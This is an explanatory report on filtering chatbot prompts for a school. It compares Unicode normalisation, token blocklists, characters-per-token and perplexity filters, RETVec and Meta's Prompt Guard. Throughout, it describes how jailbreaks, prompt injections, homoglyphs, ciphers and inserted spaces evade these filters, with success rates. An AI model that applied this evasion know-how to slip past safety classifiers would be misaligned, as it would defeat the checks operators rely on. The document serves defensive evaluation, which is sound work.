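One might expect the full Unicode table to work better than a short one. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared it with a hand-picked table of 47 pairs, mostly Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes of Latin letters, on nine detectors of AI-written text:

| | Hand-picked table | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Mappings to basic (ASCII) characters | 47 | 1,861 |
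| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detection after repair, as a share of the normal rate | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Detectors with more false positives on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full table removed more look-alikes than the short one but didn't restore detection any better, partly because it damaged ordinary text by changing capital I to lowercase l. Shill and Nandi gave the rewritten text to the detectors, but the Consortium didn't design the table for that use. A classifier trained on normal spelling will probably do better with the short table. A blocklist filter can use the full table because it compares skeletons only with other skeletons, so changing "In 1492" to "ln l492" does no harm.

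A short table needs maintenance because it can't repair a look-alike that nobody has added. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) reports a test of filters for fraudulent business emails, run with a full table and with an empty one. A classifier that relied on hand-built features caught 93.12% of disguised emails with the full table and 50.72% with the empty one. Another, which counted words and short phrases, caught over 98% either way.

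### What carries over to prompt filters

The percentages are for detecting machine-written text, so they don't transfer to detecting prompts about gambling. An AI-text detector uses patterns of style across a whole document and can still work after quite a few characters have changed, whereas a blocklist misses "casino" as soon as one letter changes. Once the table covers that letter, the blocklist match is fully restored, but a detector may still be affected by characters the cleaning missed.

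NFKC leaves a Cyrillic а unchanged whichever program reads the text next. Mady and colleagues' warning about duplicates should also apply to any trained prompt filter whose training examples include disguised prompts, because classifiers can learn to tolerate altered characters only if the altered examples remain after cleaning.

Normalisation can also prevent false positives. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human writing, and one detector then labelled 98% of it machine-written. Cleaning the text brought the figure back to 1%. A pupil can pick up invisible characters innocently by copying text from a web page or a PDF. A prompt filter that has learned to associate these characters with disguise could then wrongly flag the pupil's prompt.

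Normalisation adds negligible processing time. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a filter for employers who use a language model to assess job applications, some of which contain hidden instructions to the model. Cleaning a document of about 460 characters took 0.145 milliseconds on average.

### Text that normalisation damages

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", since it can change what the text means. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and 2¼ into 21⁄4, or twenty-one quarters. If a homework chatbot sends the normalised prompt to its model, a pupil who asks "What is 2⁵?" will get an answer to "What is 25?".

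Some invisible characters carry meaning as well. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting, and the Unicode Consortium gives the example of a word that means "a letter" with it and "names of" without it. The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a similar character. The software for cleaning scanned books described in *Institutional Books* (2026) keeps both characters for this reason but deletes zero-width spaces. It also offers a "soft" mode that uses NFC instead of NFKC, which leaves superscripts and fractions intact.

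The simplest protection is for the filter to normalise a copy of the prompt aggressively, compare it with the blocklist and then discard it. The model receives the original or a lightly cleaned version, so the arithmetic and the Persian survive. The drawback is that a disguised word the filter misses also reaches the model in disguise, and the model's refusal training may work less well on it.

A copy doesn't prevent every false positive. The Russian word сор, "litter", has the same skeleton as the English "cop", so comparing skeletons can extend the Scunthorpe problem to a second alphabet. An operator with Russian-speaking users should probably skip the comparison for words written entirely in Cyrillic, but the filter would then miss any blocked English word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "scope" can be.

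Spaces need a separate step. Shill and Nandi found that replacing each run of spaces with a single space restored detection to at least 90% of its normal rate when the extra spaces were between words. This doesn't help with "c a s i n o", which has only single spaces. Deleting every space would catch it, but would also block a pupil's question, "Who reached the Americas in October 1492?", because "Americas in October" contains "casino" once the spaces are removed. A safer rule joins only runs of single letters, though it will occasionally merge the labels in a geometry question.

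Normalisation cannot undo paraphrase, because a substitute such as "betting hall" is already in plain Latin letters. In Shill and Nandi's tests, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars, one of the better detectors, from 74% to 30%, and cleaning restored none of the altered documents. Barach similarly found that 16.7% of hidden instructions still worked after all the filtering steps, because some had unfamiliar wording that no table of characters could have caught. That test used a simulated model, so the exact share means little.

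### Repairing silently or flagging the word

An operator can also treat a mixture of alphabets as a warning sign. The standard's test assigns each character the set of scripts in which people use it. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script. A string is mixed if its characters have no script in common. "Casino" with a Cyrillic а is mixed because its other letters are Latin. The filter should test each word separately, since a pupil asking how to pronounce a Russian word may legitimately use both alphabets in one prompt.

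Flagging works even for words that aren't on the blocklist, and it records a possible attempt at disguise, which silent repair does not. But it also catches innocent text. The standard lists "Ωmega" and "Toys-Я-Us" among names that mix scripts, and a physics pupil will write "kΩ" for kilohms or "Δx" for a change in position. The standard's stricter settings allow Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean, and a looser one allows Latin with most other single scripts, but none of these allows Latin with Greek or Cyrillic. Many of the best look-alikes come from those two alphabets, but science homework also needs Greek letters.

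Flagging mixed-script words can't replace repair either. It misses words made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, which use only one script, and words in mathematical bold letters, which Unicode counts as common to all scripts. Comparing skeletons catches the Cyrillic words, and NFKC converts the bold letters to ordinary ones.

ResumeShield repairs look-alikes in the text that the model receives, and a separate scan flags mixed-script words in the original. The scan found all eight documents with homoglyphs and flagged none of the 32 clean ones, but these were synthetic CVs and probably contained few mixed-script names like "Toys-Я-Us". Barach recommends sending flagged applications to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, because a mistake harms a real applicant and unusual characters may come from the applicant's template.

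Under the same division, the homework chatbot would block a prompt only when the repaired text matches the blocklist. A prompt containing "cаsino" with a Cyrillic letter would get the same polite notice as one with the ordinary spelling, and "kΩ" would go through. The school could still count mixed-script words, and a teacher could investigate if one pupil's prompts suddenly contained many Cyrillic vowels.

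## Token-based filters: banned token sequences, characters per token and perplexity

The school could also apply its blocklist after tokenization and compare tokens instead of characters. It would store the token numbers for "casino" and block every prompt that contains them in the same order.

### Banned token sequences

"Casino" has five gaps between its six letters, and each gap can hold a cut or not, so the word divides into consecutive pieces in $2^5 = 32$ ways. "Roulette", with seven gaps, divides in 128. A tokenizer normally returns only one of these divisions for a given text, so one stored sequence per word might seem enough. But a capital letter or an inserted symbol changes the text, and the division changes with it. The five merges from the ten-word training text give these results:

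| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| casino | casino |
| casinos | casino · s |
| Casino | C · a · s · ino |
| CASINO | C · A · S · I · N · O |
| cas-ino | cas · - · ino |

A list that contains only the token "casino" matches the first two and misses the other three. A substring filter that ignores capitals misses only the last. A real vocabulary may well have a separate token for "casinos", which the token list would also miss.

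Spaces add to the problem, because most tokenizers join a space to the word that follows it. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* warns that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can all have different tokens, and that token numbers also depend on the model. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* shows that in GPT-3, an older model, "Paris" was token 40313, "Paris" after a space was 6342, and "paris" after a space was two tokens, 1582 and 271.

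Latitude, which runs the text game AI Dungeon, used token lists to keep words that players disliked out of the game's output. Some players banned "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character's death. Three forms of the word had their own tokens, but the fourth, in lower case without a leading space, did not. When a word took several tokens, the program suppressed the first one, which also suppressed harmless words with the same beginning. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may start with the token "cat". In the paper's tests, banning 8,000 overused words and phrases this way reduced the model's writing score to 28 out of 100. A program that waited for the complete string before intervening handled the same 8,000 without any loss of quality.

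An input filter can avoid that damage because it receives the whole prompt and can match only the complete sequence. It still needs an entry for every form of every word. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, bans words from answers with code called *logits_process*, which tokenizes each banned word with and without a leading space but doesn't add other capitalisations.

A known fix for this problem predates language models. Byte-pair encoding began as a way to compress files, and in *Speeding Up Pattern Matching by Text Compression*, Shibata, Kida and colleagues searched compressed files without unpacking them. They faced the same difficulty, that "the encoded pattern is not unique", and solved it by treating each token as the letters it stands for. Before the search, for each point in the keyword and each token, the program works out how much of the keyword would be matched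 after that token and whether the token's letters would complete a match on the way. If the text so far ends in "cas", the token "ino" completes "casino", and so do the three tokens "i", "n" and "o". The program therefore finds the word in all 32 of its possible tokenizations.

With this repair, a token filter finds exactly what a substring filter finds, so the only possible gain is speed. Shibata and colleagues searched a compressed collection of English texts in 0.59 seconds, compared with about 0.9 uncompressed, mostly because there was less to read from disk. A prompt is already in memory, and searching it as a string takes a fraction of a millisecond. The table Shibata and colleagues used was also small, since their encoding had at most 256 tokens. With 200,000 tokens and a blocklist whose search tree has 50,000 nodes, the full table would have ten billion cells.

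Token matching has one advantage over plain substring matching. A common word such as "alphabet" usually has its own token, so an entry for "bet" won't match it. Matching strings only at word boundaries prevents such false matches more reliably, because a tokenizer may split a rarer word so that "bet" is one of the pieces. The school would also have to rebuild its token list whenever it changed to a model with a different tokenizer. And the language model can usually understand a banned word even when it is split into tokens that aren't on the list, as Zheng and colleagues found. For blocking particular words, a string-level filter with normalisation is the better choice.

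### Characters per token

The number of tokens is more useful to a filter than their identity. Byte-pair encoding gives long tokens to strings that were common in its training text, and an enciphered word probably never appeared in that text. The five merges turn "casino" into a single token, which gives six characters per token. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "casino" becomes "fdvlqr". None of the merges apply to "fdvlqr", so it takes six tokens and has one character per token.

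Zychlinski and Kainan turned this into a filter, CPT-Filtering, which divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and blocks the prompt if the result is below a threshold. Their example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The GPT-4o tokenizer splits it into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, which is a little above OpenAI's rule of thumb of four for English. The same passage under a Caesar cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token, which is below the threshold of 2.92 for this tokenizer.

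The filter needs no training and no knowledge of the cipher. It adds almost no computation, because the server has to tokenize the prompt for the language model anyway and the only extra step is one division.

To test it, the researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways: a Caesar cipher, reversed text, leetspeak (digits in place of similar-looking letters), binary digits, and Base64, which encodes bytes using 64 characters. They then looked for the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

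| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all encodings together | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The method worked on texts as short as about three tokens, so it may also help with prompts that are only partly disguised. If a pupil writes 100 tokens of plain English at 4.8 characters each and adds ten enciphered tokens at 2.1, the average number of characters per token over the whole prompt is $(480 + 21) / 110 \approx 4.6$, far above any of the thresholds. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore slide a five-token window along the prompt and calculate the average inside it. The average drops to 2.1 when the window covers only enciphered tokens.

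They illustrate the window with a single prompt and give no error rates for it. The error rates could be much worse than the figures in the table, because a prompt of 110 tokens contains 106 windows and any one of them can trigger the filter. For example, an unusual surname followed by a date might trigger it.

### How many plain prompts would it block?

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the filter classified correctly, and the test data contained about five disguised prompts for every plain one. A program that called every prompt disguised would have scored 84%. In a real chatbot nearly all prompts are plain, so the false-positive rate matters most, and the paper doesn't give one. The reported figures do limit how high it can be:

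- There were 19,816 plain prompts and 101,844 disguised ones, 121,660 in all.
- A reported accuracy of 99.8% could be as low as 99.75% before rounding, which allows an error rate of 0.25%.
- That is at most $0.0025 \times 121{,}660 \approx 304$ errors.
- If every error was a plain prompt, the false-positive rate was $304 / 19{,}816 \approx 1.5\%$.

(Five disguised copies of 19,816 prompts would make 99,080, not 101,844. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the limit is 1.5% with either number.)

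The results for single encodings allow a closer estimate of the false-positive rate. If each test compares the 19,816 plain prompts with the same number of disguised ones at the same threshold, 99.6% accuracy means about 159 errors among 39,632 prompts. Four quite different encodings all gave this figure, so nearly all the errors probably came from the plain prompts, which the four tests share. The false-positive rate for Qwen 3 and GPT-4o would then be about 159 in 19,816, or 0.8%. The same reasoning gives 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3.

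These are good results for such a simple method, but enciphered prompts are probably rare in a school. If five of the week's 1,000 prompts were enciphered, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.8% would block all five and about eight plain ones, so most of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

### Prompts the test left out

Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. With only one number to adjust and over 100,000 prompts, this can hardly have inflated the measured accuracy for prompts of the same kind. The larger risk is that the school's prompts differ from these. The researchers don't report separate results for program code, identifiers or web addresses, which all tend to have short tokens. In *LoPace*, Ulla (2026) gives 2.8 to 3.5 characters per token for prompts that are mostly code, under an older GPT-4 tokenizer. The thresholds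 for CPT-Filtering range from 2.69 to 2.92, so the filter would probably wrongly flag some computing homework.

Mathematics may be worse because equations can have very few characters per token. If every number and symbol in "3x+5=20" takes one token, the equation has seven characters in six tokens, or about 1.2 per token. A worksheet on binary numbers would also look encoded because it contains binary, one of the five encodings, and the filter has no information about why the prompt is written that way.

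Chinese and Arabic need a separate step. A token of ordinary Chinese often contains only one or two characters, so the average falls below the threshold even when the text isn't disguised. To recognise such text, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from GPT-2, an English model released in 2019. It usually splits a Chinese character into several tokens, each containing only some of the character's bytes. Decoding these tokens one at a time produces at least one character, usually a placeholder, for each token. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") take six tokens and come back as at least six characters, whereas English text comes back at its original length. The filter can therefore identify prompts its threshold doesn't apply to, but those prompts need another check. The researchers didn't test disguised Chinese or Arabic, or plain text in languages other than English that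 use the Latin alphabet, whose words many tokenizers split into more pieces than English words.

The five encodings did not include homoglyphs either, and a filter can easily miss a single one. "Which casino has the best odds?" has 31 characters and, if each word and the question mark take one token, seven tokens, or 4.4 characters per token. If a Cyrillic а turns "casino" into four tokens, the average is still 3.1, above all four thresholds. Normalisation and a blocklist would catch this prompt. A five-token window should detect text split into single letters, though nobody has published an error rate for that.

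A token-based filter can't detect a paraphrase such as "Which betting hall has the best odds?", or a request spread over several innocent-looking sentences, because the tokens are ordinary.

### Perplexity

An older way to detect odd text uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each token. A language model predicts the next token from those before it, so it can also measure how surprising a finished text is. If the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

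$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, dividing 1 by the product and taking the *n*-th root. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "the best odds" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a gibberish token with a probability of 1/8,000 replaces "odds", the product is 1/64,000 and the perplexity rises to 40.

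Researchers first proposed perplexity filters against one kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model answer what it has learned to refuse). This kind uses a string of tokens found by computer search, which usually looks like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an early measurement in which nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested one perplexity threshold for the whole prompt and another for windows of ten tokens. When the search also tried to keep perplexity low, its strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the window filter.

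Perplexity filters work poorly against fluent jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 prompts from public sources, many of them role-play or invented scenarios, and ran them against several defences. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 test records. Google's tests on its own models, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), similarly found that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well on unreadable text but poorly on readable text.

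The Gemini researchers also expected false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, because these can have high perplexity. Measured false-positive rates vary widely. The perplexity filter in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) blocked 12% of harmless prompts about writing, reasoning and general knowledge. The one tested in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) blocked about 0.6% of everyday instructions and none of the mathematics or code. Different thresholds could easily explain the gap. Code may also have lower perplexity than the Gemini researchers expected when the model measuring it has trained on a lot of code.

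Zychlinski and Kainan compared perplexity with characters per token on their own data, using three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The perplexities of plain and disguised prompts overlapped, and the two groups separated clearly only when the researchers added characters per token. They conclude that their method detects disguise better and with less computation. They support this with graphs but give no accuracy figure for perplexity, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

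Still, there is good reason to expect some overlap in perplexity. Binary text contains only zeros and ones, so once a model has picked up the pattern, it should guess at least half the digits correctly. If each digit is one token, that would give a perplexity of about 2, which is lower than for most English. Each new token is quite predictable even though the text as a whole is very unusual. The tokens are short whether the perplexity is high or low.

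The two methods also differ in how much compute they need. A separate perplexity filter runs a language model over every prompt. The Gemini researchers point out that the extra compute can be close to zero if the operator takes the probabilities from the main model, which computes them anyway. But then the filter can no longer stop a prompt before the main model starts processing it.

### Perplexity from a table of counts

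Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the language model with a table. They went through a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts and counted how often each token followed each other token. The probability of token *b* after token *a* is then

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a, b)}{C(a)}$$

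where $C(a, b)$ is the number of times the pair occurred and $C(a)$ the number of times *a* occurred. They add 1 to the count of every pair so that an unseen one doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter calculates perplexity over a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, and the threshold is 38,276. At that setting, 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

A prompt needs more than one strange pair to reach such a high threshold. If all seven pairs have a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. If one pair is a million times rarer, the perplexity rises only to about 7,200. With two such pairs, it is about 52,000, and the filter blocks the prompt.

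The filter only looks up seven numbers per window, so it needs no graphics processor. An operator can also see which pair of tokens caused a block, much as a blocklist shows which word matched. On ordinary text, the filter's scores agree well with the perplexity from a real language model.

The original computer-search attack almost never got past the filter. Boreiko and colleagues then limited the search to strings that the filter would pass. Across ten models, the success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 89% without a filter to 82% with one. On one older model, Llama 2 7B, they compared this table-based filter with filters that used the model's own perplexity. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against both kinds, but needed about four and a half times as much computation against the model's own perplexity. The researchers think this extra computation gives a false sense of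 security. A stricter threshold, which blocked 5% of ordinary text instead of 0.1%, held the attack's success rate on this model to about 25%, but few operators would accept blocking one harmless prompt in twenty.

The table comes from mostly English text and works much worse in some other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 requests from a jailbreak benchmark into twelve languages. The requests were harmful but ordinarily worded, so the share the filter rejected indicates how it would treat ordinary prompts.

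| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | | |

The filter rejected at least 17% of the requests in every foreign language that uses Latin letters, and at most 1% in the four that don't. The alphabet fits these figures better than grammar does. The researchers attribute the differences to grammar, since Finnish and Hungarian words take many more forms than English ones, but Russian words also change a great deal and the filter rejected at most 1% of Russian requests. One possible reason the alphabet matters is that the tokenizer cuts French or Finnish words into pieces also used for English words, and these appear in an order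 that is rare in English. Russian and Chinese mostly use tokens of their own, which would rarely follow one another except in Russian and Chinese text.

The researchers didn't test whether the filter could recognise gibberish in those four languages, so the low figures don't show that it could. A school that used this filter would block more than a third of its pupils' French prompts, unless it built another table from French text or switched the filter off for French lessons.

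## Classifiers built to read disguised words: Gmail's spam filter and Meta's Prompt Guard

Characters per token and perplexity can reveal that a prompt contains an odd-looking word, but not that the word is "casino". A trained classifier can do more because it learns from labelled examples which words go with which category. If a teacher labels several thousand questions from pupils as gambling or homework, a classifier trained on them can learn that "odds" is usually harmless near "dice" and "probability" but not near "best casino".

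Most text classifiers rely on a tokenizer and share its weakness to disguised spellings. The classifier stores a row of numbers for each token and begins by replacing every token in the prompt with its row. Every training example that contains "casino" adjusts the row for "casino". A disguised spelling produces different tokens, so the classifier looks up different rows and doesn't use what it learned about casinos.

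### Three ways to split a word

The tokenizer's method partly determines how much of a disguised word stays intact. Byte-pair encoding applies the merges it learned from its training text. WordPiece and Unigram tokenization are also common in classifiers.

WordPiece splits each word from left to right. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. Pieces that continue a word start with ##, so "casinos" becomes casino · ##s. If any step finds no match, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token. In an example from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, the vocabulary contains "b" and "##u" but not "##m", so all of "bum" becomes unknown.

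Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest product, as *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (2025) explains:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i)$$

Suppose "casino", "cas" and "ino" each have a probability of 1/100 and every single letter has 1/20. The whole word scores 1/100, "cas" and "ino" together score 1/10,000, and six single letters score 1/64,000,000. Each extra piece multiplies the score by another small number, so Unigram tends to use as few pieces as possible. The tokenizer can find the best of the 32 possible splits without scoring them all, because the Viterbi algorithm moves along the word and keeps only the best split up to each letter. For six letters, that means looking at no more than 21 pieces.

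The table gives all three methods the same Latin pieces, those from the ten-word training text:

| Text | Byte-pair encoding | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| casino | casino | casino | casino |
| cassino | cas · s · ino | cas · ##s · ##ino | cas · s · ino |
| cаsino, with a Cyrillic а | c · D0 · B0 · s · ino | unknown | c · unknown · s · ino |
| c a s i n o | c · a · s · i · n · o | c · a · s · i · n · o | c · a · s · i · n · o |

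All three lose the token "casino" when the spelling changes, but WordPiece loses the most information with the Cyrillic letter. The same unknown token could stand for a rare surname or an emoji, so the classifier can't tell which word it replaced. If the classifier learned to treat unknown words as suspicious, it would also block pupils who ask about people with unusual names. A larger vocabulary that includes Cyrillic letters would avoid the unknown token, but the word would still be split into pieces, and the classifier could recognise it only if it had learned what those pieces mean together.

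A classifier could instead read single characters, so that no word would be unknown. Tao and colleagues' character-reading network also handled random character errors best. However, reading characters makes the sequences much longer, and each character carries little meaning, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*. The usual kind of network compares every position with every other, so it would make 961 comparisons for the 31 characters of "Which casino has the best odds?" but only about 49 for its seven or so tokens.

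### RETVec: 384 binary digits for a word

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google team's encoder, which reads characters without lengthening the text because it produces one vector for each word. The encoder looks up the Unicode number of each character in a word and writes it as 24 binary digits. It has room for 16 characters, so every word becomes 16 × 24 = 384 zeros and ones. More than 95% of the words in the team's collection were shorter than 16 characters.

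A small spelling change usually alters few of these digits. The Latin a is 00001100001 in binary and the Cyrillic а is 10000110000. They differ in four places, so "cаsino" with a Cyrillic а shares 380 of its 384 digits with the ordinary spelling. Leaving a letter out has a larger effect, because every later letter moves up a place. If empty places count as zeros, "csino" differs from "casino" in 15 digits.

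A small network of 230,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then compresses the 384 digits into a vector of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus about a tenth as many random strings. They made 20 copies of each and put typing errors into 16 of them. They used 22 kinds of deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps, which affected up to a quarter of a word's letters. Each training batch contained two versions of the same word. Training moved the vectors of the two versions closer together and pushed the vectors of other words away, so "casino" and "cassino" should end up close to each other.

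The encoder has no vocabulary, so it has no unknown words and needs no table of token embeddings. The tokenizers in the team's comparison had 32,000 tokens, each represented by 256 numbers, so each tokenizer needed a table of about eight million parameters.

### What the experiments found

Bursztein and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on four sets of texts, changing only the encoder or tokenizer. On undisguised text, the classifiers with RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for byte-pair encoding and 85.8% for SentencePiece, a tokenizer program that uses Unigram by default. Tolerating misspellings therefore didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text, although RETVec was slightly less accurate than some of the alternatives in one of the three kinds of classifier.

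The team then added errors to a growing share of the words. RETVec's accuracy fell more slowly than that of the tokenizers, and the team reports an advantage of up to 15% when one word in five contains an error. With common human misspellings, the advantage became noticeable only when more than 30% of the words were wrong, and few pupils misspell that many by accident. Missing letters caused RETVec the most trouble, which is consistent with the large number of digits that a deletion changes.

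Random errors are a mild test, because someone who wants to get past a filter will look for the changes that do most damage. The researchers therefore ran three published attack programs, which alter characters until a classifier makes a mistake, on 1,000 news articles that a small version of Google's BERT had learned to sort into four subjects:

| Encoder or tokenizer | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
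|---|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 25.8% | 71.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% | 67.8% |
| Whole words, split at spaces | 89.4% | 32.3% | 63.9% |
| fastText (uses groups of letters for unknown words) | 92.6% | 40.5% | 56.3% |
| RETVec's binary digits alone | 93.0% | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% | 44.8% |

Under attack, the classifier using SentencePiece did about as well as guessing among four subjects. RETVec doubled that accuracy, but the attacks still succeeded almost half the time. The last two rows show that nearly all the protection came from reading characters. The network the team trained on 1.9 billion word versions lowered the attack success rate by only another 0.8 percentage points. It helped more with random typing errors, improving on the plain binary digits by up to 15%.

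On a machine with 16 processor cores, RETVec encoded a collection of Amazon reviews in 570 seconds, compared with 877 for SentencePiece and 1,062 for byte-pair encoding. But RETVec kept more of the cores busy and used 4,789 core-seconds in total, over four times SentencePiece's 1,087. With a graphics processor, RETVec took 290 seconds, about a third of SentencePiece's 870.

### Gmail

Spammers have used look-alike letters and invisible characters for years, so Gmail was a realistic test of the encoder. Google (2023) reported that replacing the old encoder in Gmail's spam classifier with this one improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. The model's use of TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, fell by 83%.

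Bursztein and colleagues give the same 38% figure for a test on Google's internal data, where it means that the new model caught 38% of the spam the old one would have missed. It can't mean 38% more spam overall, because the old filter already caught nearly all of it. At a false-positive rate of 0.80%, detection rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That is a large improvement for a service that handles as much email as Gmail.

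RETVec's smaller encoder accounts for only part of the 83% saving. Google says the better word vectors also let it shrink the main classifier without losing accuracy. All these figures come from Google's own tests on its own mail. Unlike spam, which a person must be able to read, a disguised chatbot prompt only has to be readable by a language model.

### Prompt Guard and inserted spaces

Meta built Prompt Guard to screen text for language models. It looks for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside text, such as a web page or email, in the hope that the model will follow them. It doesn't filter by topic, so the homework chatbot's copy would pass "Which casino has the best odds?" but should block a pupil's message telling the model to ignore its instructions and discuss gambling.

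The first version of Prompt Guard, from 2024, sorted text into harmless, injection and jailbreak. Inserted spaces could make it classify an attack as harmless. Such spaces can split a familiar token into single letters, as in the last row of the tokenizer table. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* describes a fix that runs before the classifier and removes spaces that break up larger tokens.

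Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards for AI agents, which are models that act for a user, for example by reading email or running code. Prompt Guard 2 detects jailbreaks, a second tool checks the agent's reasoning, and a third scans the code it writes. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that Meta uses the set in production. In August 2026, Meta still listed Prompt Guard 2 as the current version in its documentation and told developers to move to it from the first version.

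Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's model card for both sizes of the classifier, the change makes it resistant to inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. The defence is now part of the classifier, so an operator doesn't have to add a separate cleaning step. The card gives no separate figures for disguised text, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

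Meta also dropped the injection label, which it had found too broad to be useful, and changed how it trains the classifier. For each prompt, the network produces two raw scores, *b* for benign and *m* for malicious. The standard definition of the prompt's energy is

$$E = -\log\left(e^{b} + e^{m}\right)$$

If *b* is 3 and *m* is −2, the energy is about −3. If *b* rises to 12, the energy falls to −12. Ordinary training slightly rewards the network for becoming more certain about a harmless example, and the network can become more certain by memorising quirks of its training data. Meta discourages this by adding a penalty when the energy of a harmless prompt becomes strongly negative.

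Meta names the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 after the 86 million and 22 million parameters in their main networks. Those counts exclude the tables that store a row of numbers for each token. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the larger model's full size as 278.8 million parameters and its vocabulary as 251,000 tokens. At 768 numbers per token, its table has about 193 million parameters and takes up about 770 megabytes, while all of RETVec takes up less than one megabyte.

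| Meta's figures | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Prompt Guard 2, 86M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at 1% false positives, English jailbreaks | 21.2% | 88.7% | 97.5% |
| AUC, English | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| AUC, several languages | 0.983 | 0.942 | 0.995 |
| Time for 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms | 92.4 ms |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Prompt Guard 1 had an AUC of 0.987 but caught barely a fifth of the attacks. This can happen if a few harmless prompts get very high scores. If 2% of them scored above every attack and the rest scored below, the AUC would be 0.98, but a threshold that blocked only 1% of harmless prompts would catch no attacks. Meta credits the new training penalty for the rise to 97.5% and doesn't mention the tokenizer as a cause.

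Both sizes take far longer to run than a keyword list, but their delay is short compared with the second or more that a language model takes to answer. The smaller one would suit a school with little computing power, but not for French lessons, because its base model is English-only. A school could also rent the larger one. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens, so a week's 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would cost less than half a cent.

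The models read at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and check each one, and DragonHPC's program uses the highest segment score. Using the highest score raises the false-positive rate for long texts. If each segment of a harmless six-segment essay had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the essay would have a nearly 6% chance of being flagged.

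### Independent tests of Prompt Guard

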